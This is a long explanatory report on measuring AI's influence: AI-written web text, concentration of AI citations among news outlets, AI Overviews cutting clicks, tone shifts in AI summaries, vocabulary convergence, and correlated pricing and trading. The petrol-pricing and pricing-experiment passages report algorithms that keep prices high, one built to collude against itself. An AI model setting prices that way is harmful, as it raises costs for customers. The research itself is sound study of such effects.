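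Many people find pages through search engines rather than by following links at random. Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* examined Google's results for 31,493 search terms in June 2025. Its detector classified 14% of the articles in the results, and only 7% of those in first place, as AI-written, at a time when AI was writing about half of new articles. The detector had a false-positive rate of 4.2% and a sensitivity of 99.4%. Correcting for these errors lowers the two figures to about 10% and 3%, so the gap between AI's share of new articles and its share of Google's results is probably larger than Graphite reported.

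Research on Bing found less of a gap. He and Govindan searched for the titles of 10,000 how-to articles in 2025, and 13.6% of the sites in the results consisted mostly of AI text. About two-thirds of the searches returned at least one such site in the top 20. An earlier study using similar searches, *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (2025), found that mostly-AI sites made up 9.8% of the sites in Bing's results but only 4.3% of a random sample of the web. But the random sample included many older sites. Among sites that Common Crawl first copied in 2024 or 2025, the share was 10.1%, so the difference may be due to Bing showing newer sites.

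All of these studies leave out a lot of AI text that people read. Common Crawl doesn't copy chatbot answers, because nobody publishes them as web pages. It also misses most content in apps and behind logins, including much of social media. Visokay and colleagues also exclude individual posts, because detectors are unreliable on short texts. If people stopped visiting websites and asked chatbots instead, AI text could rise to nearly 100% of what they read without becoming more common on the web.

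Exposure to AI-written articles also doesn't measure their influence. The detector flagged 81% of weather articles at Advance Publications' papers. If a journalist and an AI system would write the same forecast, readers will act the same way whichever one writes it, so the AI has no power over them in Dahl's sense. An AI-written article that leaves out one candidate's reply to an accusation could change some votes, but it adds no more to prevalence than a weather report does.

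### Whose model, and whose interests?

None of these studies records which company's model wrote the flagged text. Methods that estimate prevalence from changes in word frequency, without judging individual texts, don't identify the developer either. If a single developer's model had produced all the AI text on the web, the HHI for the authorship of that text would be 10,000. If twelve developers had produced equal amounts, it would be about 830. Prevalence would be 24% in both cases, but in the first, one change to one model, such as a new tendency to recommend certain products, could affect a large part of what people publish.

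Identifying the model that wrote a text wouldn't be enough to show that its developer gained influence, because the person using the model normally chooses what the text is for. Russell and colleagues found AI use in 4.6% of opinion pieces at *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* in the summer of 2025, compared with 0.7% of those papers' news articles. Guest contributors, including politicians and chief executives, wrote most of the flagged pieces. A senator who has AI draft an article supporting the senator's own bill gains influence from it. The developer gains influence only if the model changed the argument, for example by softening a criticism of AI companies. To find that out, a researcher would need to know what the senator would have written without the model.

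Website owners can also gain. He and Govindan found that many mostly-AI sites share an owner, and that such sites sell goods and services more often than other sites. With AI, one person can run a hundred sites that appear independent and all recommend the same product. A detector might flag every one of them, but the resulting count of AI-written sites wouldn't show that one person controls them.

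## Do AI systems narrow the range of news sources people see?

AI systems influence what people read by choosing sources as well as by writing text. When ChatGPT answers a question about an election, or Google shows an AI-written summary (an AI Overview) above its search results, the system draws on a handful of outlets and usually links to them. If most people relied on a few such systems, the outlets those systems use most could gain readers at the expense of the rest. Citations in AI answers are more concentrated among a few news outlets than people's visits are. But most readers never click on the citations, so it is unclear how much this has changed what they read.

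### Measures from before AI

The simplest measure of media concentration is a count of owners. Carragher and Carley (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, write that about fifty companies owned half of the US media in 1983, and only six did by 2000. This measure relies on the assumption that owners decide what their outlets publish, and it gives an owner with a thousand readers the same weight as one with ten million. An HHI based on audience shares accounts for audience size but gives small outlets almost no weight. The economist Eli Noam therefore divides the HHI by the square root of the number of owners, on the assumption that each extra voice adds something to public debate even if few people hear it.

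The two indexes can rank countries differently. The United Kingdom has 215 identified owners of news sites and an HHI of 1,877, mainly because the BBC has 40% of the traffic. Türkiye has 26 owners but a lower HHI of 1,360. Noam's index reverses the order, giving 1,877/√215 = 128 for the United Kingdom and 1,360/√26 = 267 for Türkiye.

Neither index accounts for how many other sources each reader has, but a measure by the economist Andrea Prat does. *Media Power* (Prat, 2018) defines a media organisation's power as its ability to make voters choose differently than they would if reporting were unbiased, which is close to Dahl's definition of power. The measure divides each voter's attention among the sources they follow, and a source's attention share is its average over all voters. Suppose half the voters follow only channel A, and the other half split their attention equally between channel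 B and four other sources. Both channels reach half the electorate, but A's attention share is 50% and B's is 10%.

Prat uses a news source's attention share to calculate an upper limit on its power, which Kennedy and Prat (2019) describe as the largest share of votes the source could swing. The actual effect depends on how easily voters change their minds. According to Columbia Business School, a source that alone reached the whole electorate could swing every vote if all voters were naive, and none if they were all sophisticated. Real electorates are somewhere between these extremes, and audience figures don't measure how easily voters are swayed.

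### How concentrated are AI citations?

Carragher and Carley identified the owners of 9,761 news sites using Wikipedia and its sister database Wikidata, and combined this with estimates of each site's traffic. They calculated an HHI for each of the 77 countries where they could identify at least five owners. The median country's effective number of owners was 4.5. Grouping sites by owner, rather than counting each site separately, made the typical country's HHI 1.3 times as high.

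These figures seem to reflect power inside newsrooms. Across 55 countries, journalists reported more pressure from owners where ownership was more concentrated, with a correlation of 0.32. A measure that did not account for ownership had no clear correlation with this pressure. Carragher and Carley found no such link between concentration and public trust in the news.

The study's main source for AI citations is Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing data. Ahrefs collects the answers that five AI systems give to common Google questions and counts how often each site appears as a source. A smaller collection of real users' questions, Search Arena, brings the total to seven systems. The table shows how concentrated the five systems' citations were compared with traffic to the same outlets. A figure of 2 means the citations had twice the HHI of the traffic in the median country.

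| AI system | Citation HHI ÷ traffic HHI, by outlet | The same, by owner |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 2.08 | 1.79 |
| Copilot | 1.60 | 1.33 |
| Google AI Overviews | 1.57 | 1.34 |
| ChatGPT | 1.35 | 1.33 |
| Grok | 1.23 | 1.11 |

Citations were more concentrated than traffic in 67 to 86% of countries, depending on the system. The systems also tended to cite the same outlets, and this overlap was greater than their shared tendency to cite popular sites would explain. But the most-cited outlet was also the most-visited one in only 21 of 76 countries.

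Carragher and Carley also looked for a preference for state-controlled media. They found none in the Ahrefs data, which come mostly from questions in English. In Search Arena, they examined questions in a country's own language and citations to that country's outlets, and found that AI systems cited state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with the same share of traffic.

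That ratio reflects a shortage of citations to large commercial outlets more than an excess of citations to state media. State-controlled outlets got 1.01 times as many citations as their traffic would predict, while the matching commercial outlets got only 0.61 times as many. The ratio also depends heavily on Russia and China, which account for 58% of the 2,961 citations and at least 86% of those to state-controlled outlets. In Ukraine, a single citation put state media at 87 times their expected level. Still, the language of the question made a large difference, which anyone monitoring AI systems only in English would miss. Questions in Russian produced 5.3 times as many citations to Russian state media as questions in English, and questions in Mandarin produced 2.5 times as many to Chinese state media.

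### What if readers followed the citations?

Carragher and Carley compared AI with an ordinary media merger, Paramount Skydance's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery in October 2026, which put CBS News and CNN under one owner. In their data, the merger raises US media concentration by 9.9%. It would rise by 33.3% in their hypothetical scenario, where all search traffic passes through Google's AI Overviews and readers divide their attention in proportion to the citations.

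Suppose four outlets have 40, 30, 20 and 10% of a country's news traffic and 60, 20, 15 and 5% of AI citations. If 30% of attention follows the citations, the largest outlet's share becomes 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 60 = 46%. The others end up with 27, 18.5 and 8.5%. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of concentration, rises from 3,000 to about 3,260.

Concentrated citations don't always make attention more concentrated. If the AI system instead gave the four outlets, from largest to smallest, 5, 15, 20 and 60% of its citations, the citations would be just as concentrated as before. But the outlets' shares of attention would become 29.5, 25.5, 20 and 25%, and the HHI would drop to about 2,550. The effect depends on whether AI systems favour outlets that are already large. On balance they seem to, since concentration would rise in 49 of the 67 countries to which Carragher and Carley applied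 the scenario.

The 33.3% is also an extreme case, because Google doesn't show an overview for every search. If overviews handled 42% of searches, as they did in an experiment in early 2026, US concentration would rise by at most 0.42 × 33.3 = 14%. This is an upper limit because the HHI squares shares, so moving part of the attention produces a less than proportional part of the full rise. In the four-outlet example, concentration would rise by 1,250 points if all attention followed the citations, but the first 30% of attention produces only a fifth of that rise. The 14% limit is above the merger's 9.9%, but the actual rise could be below 9.9%. The percentage of news searches that get an overview is uncertain. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) notes that Google disables overviews for many searches about breaking news, but the think tank IPPR got one for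 61 of 100 randomly generated news queries in a small British test.

### Do the citation figures hold up?

An AI answer typically cites only a few sources, and Carragher and Carley concede that this may make some extra concentration unavoidable. But citing few sources per answer does not by itself make citations more concentrated than traffic. If a system cited one outlet per answer and picked outlets in proportion to their traffic, its citations would match the traffic over thousands of answers, whereas a system that always picked the most popular outlet would give that outlet every citation.

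Small samples also raise the HHI. When a researcher records n citations that follow traffic shares at random, the sample's HHI is too high by an average of (10,000 − HHI)/n. With 20 citations, a true HHI of 3,000 would appear as 3,350, and one of 1,000 as 1,450. The proportional error is larger where concentration is low. Carragher and Carley found that AI raised concentration by the largest proportion in the least concentrated countries. Small samples could explain part of that pattern wherever citations were few.

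The ownership data have gaps too. Only 1,653 of the 4,584 news sites that AI systems cited have a known owner. The ownership labels cover 70% of news traffic, and countries with poorer coverage tend to look more concentrated. Wikipedia is also slow to record sales of newspapers. These problems affect the figures by owner but not those by outlet, which show an even larger difference between citations and traffic.

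Other researchers have measured the visits that AI systems send to news sites, because people don't click on every citation. *LLMs as Gatekeepers* (Zhou, Proserpio and Goli, 2026) used estimates of monthly traffic to 8,082 news and media sites. In 2025, the HHI of visits from ordinary search was 57, compared with 166 for Grok and 475 for Perplexity, an AI search engine. The effective number of sites was about 175 for ordinary search, 60 for Grok and 21 for Perplexity.

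The result reverses when all websites are counted, not only news sites. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, tracked the browsing of US households and found that Google's referrals were 3.5 times as concentrated as ChatGPT's. Google sends many people to a few huge sites such as Reddit, Amazon and TikTok, most of which a study of news leaves out. ChatGPT sends relatively more people to academic publishers, reference works and software tools. But an individual household's visits from ChatGPT were no more varied than its visits from Google, and among households that clicked often they were less varied. ChatGPT's referrals were apparently less concentrated overall because different households went to different specialist sites.

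AI systems can narrow the range of sources people see without making those sources less reliable. Zhou and colleagues found that AI systems sent readers to more factually reliable sites, on average, than ordinary search did. By contrast, *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) found that AI search cited more low-credibility sites and fewer high-credibility ones. Both studies found a shift towards larger or fewer sites.

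The ranking of AI systems is much less consistent across studies. Perplexity was the most concentrated system in Zhou and colleagues' data, but in Yang (2025), *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, Perplexity's top twenty news sources received only 28.5% of its news citations, compared with 67.3% for OpenAI's models. Regulators should be wary of singling out one assistant based on such figures.

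### Contracts and blocked crawlers

Publishers partly determine which outlets AI systems can cite. IPPR's *Revealed* (2026) reports that the BBC, Britain's most popular news outlet, did not appear in any of ChatGPT's or Gemini's answers to 100 news queries, while *The Guardian* appeared in 58% of ChatGPT's answers. The BBC has tried to stop AI companies from using its articles, whereas *The Guardian* has a licensing agreement with OpenAI. AI Overviews still used the BBC for about half of the queries that produced an overview. The percentages are rough because there were only 100 queries, but the BBC's absence from both ChatGPT's and Gemini's answers is unlikely to be due to chance.

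Publishers can block an AI company's crawler, the software that fetches their pages. Zhou and colleagues found that large and reliable outlets do so most often. Blocking Perplexity's crawler cut a site's visits from Perplexity by 46 to 48%, and most of the lost visits went to other large sites that had not blocked it. Blocking therefore increases concentration among the sites that remain and does not help small competitors.

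A single snapshot of citations is hard to interpret because one new contract between an AI company and a newspaper group could change what millions of users read, and a citation count would show the change but not its cause. If a licence led an assistant to prefer one newspaper, the AI company and the newspaper would share the resulting influence.

### What happens to the visits

The best evidence on AI Overviews comes from a randomised experiment reported in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026), in which 1,065 people in the United States installed a browser extension for two weeks. For one randomly chosen group, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up. A control group saw Google as usual. More than 95% of people in these two groups noticed no change or were unsure. A third group had to use Google's conversational AI Mode, but so many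 dropped out or bypassed the extension that their results are only suggestive.

Google produced an overview for about 42% of searches. In these searches, people clicked on an average of 0.61 outside links when the extension hid the overview and 0.38 when they could see it, a fall of 38%. The share of searches without any such click rose from 54% to 72%. In searches that triggered no overview, which served as a check, the two groups behaved almost identically. Agarwal and Sen later revised the fall in clicks to 39.8%. Their original figures imply a fall of about 15% across all searches, with or without an overview.

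People didn't search more often to make up for it, and those who saw overviews were no happier with their search results. Links inside the overviews attracted only about 8% of all clicks. In early 2026, then, overviews mostly led people to skip visiting websites, which is far from the scenario in which readers divide their attention according to AI citations.

The experiment covered all kinds of websites but only desktop computers, so the effect on news could be larger or smaller. Other studies also link AI answers to fewer website visits. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) found that AI Overviews substantially reduced search traffic to English Wikipedia. Shi and colleagues recorded a visit to an outside site in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google searches, though people also use ChatGPT for tasks that need no website.

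A fall in clicks concentrates news traffic when small outlets lose a larger fraction of their visits than large ones. If every outlet lost 40% of its visits, all shares would stay the same. But outlets differ in how much they depend on search. Suppose a large newspaper has 60 visits, 10 of them from search, and a small one has 40, 30 of them from search. If an AI system cuts both papers' search visits by 40%, the large paper keeps 56 visits and the small one 28, so the large paper's share rises from 60% to 67%. A study summarised by UCLA Anderson Review found a similar pattern across the web. After people adopted AI chatbots, their use of generally small sites dropped by 41.8%, while traffic to the 500 largest sites showed no significant decline.

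Measures of media concentration also need a rule for counting what people read in AI answers. In the four-outlet example, crediting that reading to the cited outlets raised the HHI from 3,000 to 3,260. If 30% of reading moves to a single AI assistant and the analyst counts the assistant as a fifth source, the shares become 28, 21, 14, 7 and 30%, and the HHI drops to 2,370. The same shift in reading then appears to increase media diversity, even though one company now writes more of what people read than any of the four outlets does.

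### How many people get news from AI

The Reuters Institute's annual survey covers almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. In 2026, 10% said they used AI chatbots for news every week, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% called AI their main source of news. Weekly use was 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest.

These figures suggest that chatbots had little power over news audiences in Prat's sense. If 10% of people follow a chatbot and four other news sources, chatbots' combined attention share is 2%. Kennedy and Prat found at least one media organisation with an attention share of 8% or more in each of the 36 countries they studied. Chatbot users are also unusually keen on news, so many probably have more than four other sources.

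But the survey question covers only standalone chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Someone who reads an AI Overview may think of it as using Google, or may not notice it at all. Google shows overviews so often that they could easily reach more people with news than chatbots do without changing the headline figure.

People's reports of their own clicking are also doubtful. In 27 of the markets, the Reuters Institute found that 9% of people used chatbots for news, and 4% of all respondents, or nearly half of those users, said they always or often clicked through to the original source. In Shi and colleagues' browsing records, about one ChatGPT session in twenty led to any outside site. Few of the recorded sessions concerned news, but the gap still makes the survey answers hard to believe.

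### More topics from one publisher

AI answers can also widen what people read. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, ran an experiment with 37,561 readers who searched *The Washington Post*'s website in late 2024. One group saw ordinary results, and the other also saw an AI answer that cited up to five articles. The AI answer raised the effective number of topics per reader, calculated much like the effective number of firms, from 4.6 to 5.6. It also lowered the share of the average reader's consumption that went to the ten most popular topics from 41% to 37%, and gave readers more information in common.

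The benefit came mostly from the answers themselves. When Lee and colleagues counted only the articles that people opened, individual readers' range of topics did not differ significantly between the groups. Their wider measure counted any answer shown on the screen as read, though some people surely ignored it.

Every article in the experiment also came from one newspaper, so an HHI by publisher would have been 10,000 for both groups, however many topics they read about. Similarly, a reader could ask an assistant about twenty subjects and get twenty answers based on *The Guardian*. Lee and colleagues also distinguish topic diversity from source diversity, and suggest that AI search across many publishers could broaden topics while concentrating sources.

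### Could the wording matter more than the sources?

If most people read the answer and skip the links, the assistant's wording may affect them more than its choice of outlets. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) studied wording separately from outlet choice by having the AI features of three web browsers summarise the same 13,777 US news articles. An AI model then rated the political slant and emotional tone of each article and each of the 41,331 summaries.

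The browsers' summaries were usually calmer and more neutral than the articles. They toned down anger in 56% of the articles that expressed it, and only 2.5% of sentences in the average summary contradicted the original. Microsoft Edge gave 53% of right-leaning articles a more neutral summary, compared with 34% of left-leaning ones. Google Chrome and Perplexity's Comet showed no clear difference on this measure, but all three browsers softened praise of Republicans more often than criticism of them. Xia and colleagues suggest that articles may express praise and criticism in different ways, which would make one easier to neutralise.

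Counting sources cannot detect changes that AI summaries make to the tone of the news. If every Edge user read summaries instead of articles, each outlet would keep the same share of citations even as Microsoft's software changed the tone of all their coverage. Aral and colleagues also found that AI search gives less varied answers than traditional search in every category they examined. Even a million users of one assistant may read nearly the same version of a story, though users of other assistants might read different ones.

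An AI company can also decide when to show AI answers. Aral and colleagues sent Google the same queries in 2024 and 2025, and the share of Covid queries that returned an AI answer rose from 1% to 66%. Because the queries were identical, the change must have come from Google, not its users. Aral and colleagues link the change to the new US administration, but the timing alone can't show why Google made it.

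*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) found in an experiment that the wording of summaries in search results can change people's opinions. Nobody has yet compared the effect of wording with that of source selection on the same readers. A researcher could randomly give some people an assistant's usual answer, others a reworded answer based on the same articles, and a third group an answer based on different outlets. The differences in what the groups then believed would be close to Dahl's measure of power.

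## Can similar behaviour reveal that many people and firms rely on the same AI?

If a million people ask one AI assistant how to phrase a sentence, what price to charge or which shares to buy, their choices may become more alike. This similarity would appear in existing records, such as scientific papers, petrol prices and stock trades, even if nobody reported using the assistant in a survey. Similarity is also closer to an effect, in Dahl's sense, than the number of users is. But it is hard to attribute to AI, because people also act alike when they read the same news, follow the same fashions and obey the same laws.

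Even slight similarity can matter. Suppose N investors each misjudge the value of a share. Their errors have variance σ², and the correlation between any two investors' errors is ρ. The variance of their average error is then:

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / N)

If 10,000 investors make independent errors, the correlation between their errors, ρ, is zero, and their average error is typically 1% as large as a single investor's. If a shared adviser raises ρ to 0.1, the average error is 32% as large as a single investor's, and adding more investors hardly reduces it.

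### Excess words in scientific papers

Epidemiologists measure a pandemic's toll by comparing deaths with the number expected without it. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, applied the same method to words. They took 15.1 million abstracts of biomedical papers from 2010 to 2024, calculated what share of each year's abstracts contained each word, and extended the trend of 2021 and 2022 to 2024. "Delves" was 28 times as common in 2024 as the trend predicted. The share of abstracts containing "potential", a much more ordinary word, was 5.2 percentage points higher than predicted, which suggests that a language model had worked on at least 5.2% of that year's abstracts.

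Combining marker words gives a higher minimum estimate of AI use. The share of abstracts with at least one of 291 rarer marker words was 13.6 percentage points above the trend. For a separate set of ten common words, including "crucial" and "insights", the gap was 13.4 points. Kobak and colleagues concluded that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts. The true share could be much higher, since an AI-edited abstract may contain none of these words, or only ones that its author would have used anyway.

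A new research topic can't easily explain why specialists in unrelated fields all began to write "underscores". The Covid pandemic produced up to 190 excess words in a year, nearly all of them about content, such as "remdesivir". There were 454 excess words in 2024, nearly all of them matters of style, and two-thirds of the style words were verbs. An ordinary fashion is also an unlikely cause, because no word rose more than one point above its trend in any year from 2013 to 2019.

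Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, turned the minimum into an estimate. In December 2025 the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, compared with an expected 33%. The gap is 17 points, but the word can only reveal AI editing in the 67% of abstracts that would otherwise have lacked it. The minimum is therefore 17/67, or 25%:

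AI share ≥ (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

The two sides are nearly equal if almost every AI-edited text contains a marker, so Holzwarth and colleagues chose enough marker words to make that likely. They estimated that 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers showed signs of AI assistance in December 2025. A full paper counts as AI-assisted even if AI polished only one paragraph. For random 255-word passages, the estimate was 68% in discussion sections and 32% in methods sections.

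They also found direct evidence of convergence. Before 2023, the marker words were much rarer in papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers than in papers from countries where most people are. By 2025, the words were almost equally common in both groups.

The main weakness is that the expected frequency is based on a trend that ended three years earlier. Kobak and colleagues also note that the method can't distinguish authors who use AI from those who have picked up its vocabulary, or one company's model from another's. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, a 2026 study of changes in writing, looked for words that became more common both in real papers and in a language model's paraphrases of older papers. The paraphrases kept the older papers' topics, so new topics couldn't explain the overlap. The study concluded that topics and AI had both changed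 scientific vocabulary.

A fixed list of marker words also goes out of date. *Beyond Via* (2026) reports that newer models have stopped using "delve" and "intricate". According to earlier research cited in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), several marker words became much rarer in early 2024, once people knew them as signs of AI, while "significant" kept becoming more common. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (Hubarava and Ineichen, 2026) reports a similar mix of falling and rising words in preprints, along with longer words and simpler sentence structures. Counting only "delve" would have suggested that AI use was falling while it was still rising.

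### From writing to speech

Unscripted speech is a better test than published text of whether people have absorbed an AI system's habits, because a chatbot can put a word like "delve" into someone's text without the person having thought of it. In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) analysed 824,634 podcast episodes that they had screened for spontaneous conversation. They compared "delve" with a synthetic control, a weighted mixture of other words that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release.

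In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% more common than its control between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release. In sports podcasts, it was slightly less common than its control. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most strongly, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, 13 of them clearly so.

An experiment with 496 people supports a causal explanation. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". Three minutes after the game, with no chatbot present, they used the chatbot's word in 58% of descriptions and the other in 23%. Random assignment rules out fashion as the cause, but three minutes is a short time, and the experiment can't show how much of the change in podcasts came from ChatGPT.

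*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) found a moderate rise in AI-associated words in unscripted speech but could not establish the cause. It also notes that AI may be amplifying words that were already spreading. In that case, AI would still be influencing speech, but less than the raw increase suggests.

"Delve" later dropped below its control. The decline began around the time OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-4o, to free users and people began to recognise the word as a sign of AI, and either could have caused it. Yakura and colleagues point out that AI's influence had been unusually easy to measure, because for about 18 months most users had talked to a single model with very distinctive habits. If people now divide their time among ten models with blander vocabularies, their speech may show less sign of AI even though they use it more.

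### Do different models give the same answers?

Concentration measures treat each developer as a separate source. If different developers' models give nearly the same answers, a market with ten suppliers could still produce much the same behaviour as a monopoly.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers from each model to each of a set of open-ended requests and scored how similar the answers were in meaning. Different models' answers were 71 to 82% similar on average. But answers to the same request, such as two poems about the sea, will resemble each other whoever writes them. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that the study compared answers to the same request with answers to different requests, which makes similarity easy to find, and that it had no human answers for comparison.

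*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) covers 23 models and 13 languages, and in every language the models' answers were more alike than people's. The average similarity score was 0.857 for repeated answers from one model and 0.750 for answers from different models. Switching models therefore adds some variety, but less than asking different people would.

Similar trades may not reveal a common supplier either. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) tested seven models on trading decisions in 64 scenarios. The more capable two models were, the more likely they were to make the same trades that failed to correct a wrong price. Sharing a developer made no significant difference, but seven models form only 21 pairs, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, banks shouldn't assume that systems from different suppliers will make different mistakes.

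### Petrol prices in Germany

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, the best-known study of pricing software, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) had to infer which German petrol stations used it because no public record showed who had adopted it. Advanced pricing software became widely available there in 2017. They looked for sudden, lasting shifts in how many times a day a station changed its price, how large the changes were, and how quickly it responded to a rival. Most of the shifts they found came at around the time the software became available.

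Comparing adopters with other stations would still have been misleading, because a station might buy the software when it already expected higher profits. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption decisions at the brand's headquarters to predict adoption by individual stations. A headquarters decision affects many stations at once, so it depends less on conditions in any one town.

The 2020 working paper by Assad and co-authors reports that adopting the software raised margins by 9%, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted it and rose by 28% if both did. If the software had raised margins just by predicting demand better, it should have raised them at stations without competitors too.

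A likely explanation is that fast responses make price cuts pointless. Suppose a station gains 100 customers an hour by undercutting its neighbour. The cut brings in 1,000 customers if the neighbour takes ten hours to respond, but only about eight if the neighbour's software matches it in five minutes. When both stations respond that fast, neither has much reason to cut its price, and prices can stay high without any agreement between them. Assad and colleagues knew of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the software firms or petrol brands.

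The study shows that researchers can detect algorithm use from behaviour alone. But the three habits don't identify the software's supplier, so two stations with higher margins may have used the same product or competing ones. Prices can also rise without shared adoption. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites evidence that when some sellers adopt faster pricing technology, prices rise for all sellers. It adds that most research on algorithmic collusion covers markets with only two firms, where collusion is easiest to sustain.

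People can also keep a shared AI from producing similar behaviour. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants could choose to use a pricing algorithm that colludes when it plays against itself. Between 45% and 86% adopted it, depending on the round and the rules, but there was only limited evidence that it increased collusion. Some participants kept overriding the algorithm, and others undercut its prices.

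### What financial supervisors can see

Financial supervisors worry about dependence on a shared AI supplier and about correlated trading. If hundreds of banks depend on one model, its failure could interrupt them all, and its mistakes could make them all sell the same assets at once. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, proposed indicators for both risks in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (October 2025). The table shows some of these indicators, with the main gap in each.

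| Proposed indicator | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Number of institutions using each widely used model or source of training data | A common source | Different models that behave alike |
| Number of critical AI services that depend on one supplier or a closely connected group | Damage from a supplier's failure | Services that institutions wrongly consider unimportant |
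| Cost and time needed to switch suppliers | How hard it is to escape a supplier | Whether a replacement would make the same mistakes |
| Statistical association between AI adoption and correlated prices | Convergence in markets | Whether AI caused it |
| Degree of autonomy of AI in trading, lending and investment | Whether people could interrupt a common reaction | People who approve whatever the AI proposes |

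Supervisors have made more progress tracking AI suppliers than detecting correlated trading. When British surveys asked financial firms to name their main providers of AI models, the top three received 44% of mentions in 2024, up from 18% in 2022. These shares don't show how much business depends on each provider. The firms rated only about 16% of their AI applications from outside suppliers as highly important to their business.

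The FSB has only proxies for correlated trading. It says that direct measures, such as records of how AI models interact or stress test results, are not available, and that there is still little evidence of AI-driven correlations affecting markets. It received 28 responses to a survey of authorities, and only a few respondents collected any information on the subject. A wave of selling can be over within an hour, but fewer than half of the respondents gathered data on AI every year, and none did so more often.

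Supervisors also have trouble tracing AI suppliers beyond the firms they regulate. Many of these suppliers are outside their authority, and a bank may not know which cloud or chip company its supplier depends on. Institutions also define outside models differently, so some that buy and modify a model report it as the supplier's, while others report it as their own. If fifty banks adapted the same model and half called it their own, a count of outside models would miss 25 banks.

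The FSB returned to the subject in June 2026 with a consultation, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). According to the law firm Orrick (2026), the twelve practices include managing concentration in the AI supply chain. The practices are for individual institutions, which can see their own suppliers but not whether their competitors' systems are about to make the same trade.

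### Switching off the common source

A chatbot outage can help separate AI from other causes of similar behaviour. News and regulation continue to influence people while the chatbot is down, so if their behaviour becomes less alike during the outage and more alike afterwards, the chatbot is a likely cause.

*Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) used ChatGPT outages to test whether investors rely on it at all. Trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was about 6% lower than usual during eight major outages in 2023. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) used the same method to study similar behaviour, with 21 outages during US trading hours in 2023 and 2024. It compares each five-minute period of an outage with the same time of day on the previous five trading days.

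During ChatGPT outages, trading by small investors fell by 5.6%, and share prices moved together less. A single common factor explained 11.4% of the variation in returns across the market, down from the usual 17.0%. Market-wide volatility fell by 27.5%, and firm-specific volatility by only 12.1%. This is what the formula for average errors would predict if ChatGPT had been making investors' mistakes more alike.

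The evidence for people making the same trades is less direct. The imbalance between small investors' purchases and sales is probably the plainest sign of herding, and its size did not change significantly during outages, though it became less steady. Lower trading volume can also make prices look less correlated over five-minute intervals, because each price takes longer to reflect shared news. The study has no records of what individual investors asked ChatGPT or how they then traded.

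A link between trades and the content of AI advice would be stronger evidence that investors rely on the same AI. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) describes research that compared trades with a measure of AI sentiment about companies. Small investors' trades began to follow this measure almost immediately after ChatGPT's release and stopped following it during outages.

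An outage can also fail to reveal dependence on AI. *AIDA* (Wu, 2026) compares 5,868 AI outages and other disruptions at 30 providers with activity on Ethereum, a public blockchain where automated programs trade digital assets. On the day of an eight-hour disruption, the number of traders releasing new trading programs fell to about two-thirds of its expected level, but programs already running traded as usual. If one AI model had written a thousand of these programs with the same flaw, they would all keep making the same mistake during the outage. People may behave similarly, since participants in Yakura and colleagues' experiment kept using the chatbot's words after it was gone.

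A ban lasts longer than most outages and may affect only one country. In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues used Italy's unexpected ban on ChatGPT to compare Italian financial analysts with foreign analysts covering the same companies. Both groups had the same company news, but the Italians used less AI and issued fewer forecasts during the ban. The same comparison could test whether AI makes forecasts more similar, by measuring whether the Italians' forecasts differed more from one another during the ban.

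By contrast, studies of staggered adoption compare people or firms that start using AI at different times. The petrol study is the clearest example here, though its adoption dates are estimates. Ideally, a researcher studying language models would have actual adoption dates from the companies that use them.

Model updates could help identify which AI is the common source. Suppose developer A updates its model, and that week the correlation between the prices of shops that use it rises from 0.30 to 0.40, while the correlation for shops that use developer B's model rises from 0.30 to 0.33. Something that affects all shops, such as a tax change, could explain an increase of 0.03, and the update would then account for the other 0.07. The research on "delve" comes close to this design but lacks separate groups of speakers who used different models. Wu's registry allows a similar comparison between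 outages at different providers.

### Common source or deliberate steering?

ChatGPT's preference for "delve" emerged from training, and later models lost it. Nothing in the studies of the word suggests that OpenAI wanted people to say it. Under Dahl's definition, ChatGPT still had a little power over podcasters' speech, because they spoke differently than they otherwise would have, but no person was using that power. In Germany, higher margins benefited petrol stations, but the stations need not have intended to coordinate and may not have known that their neighbours used similar software.

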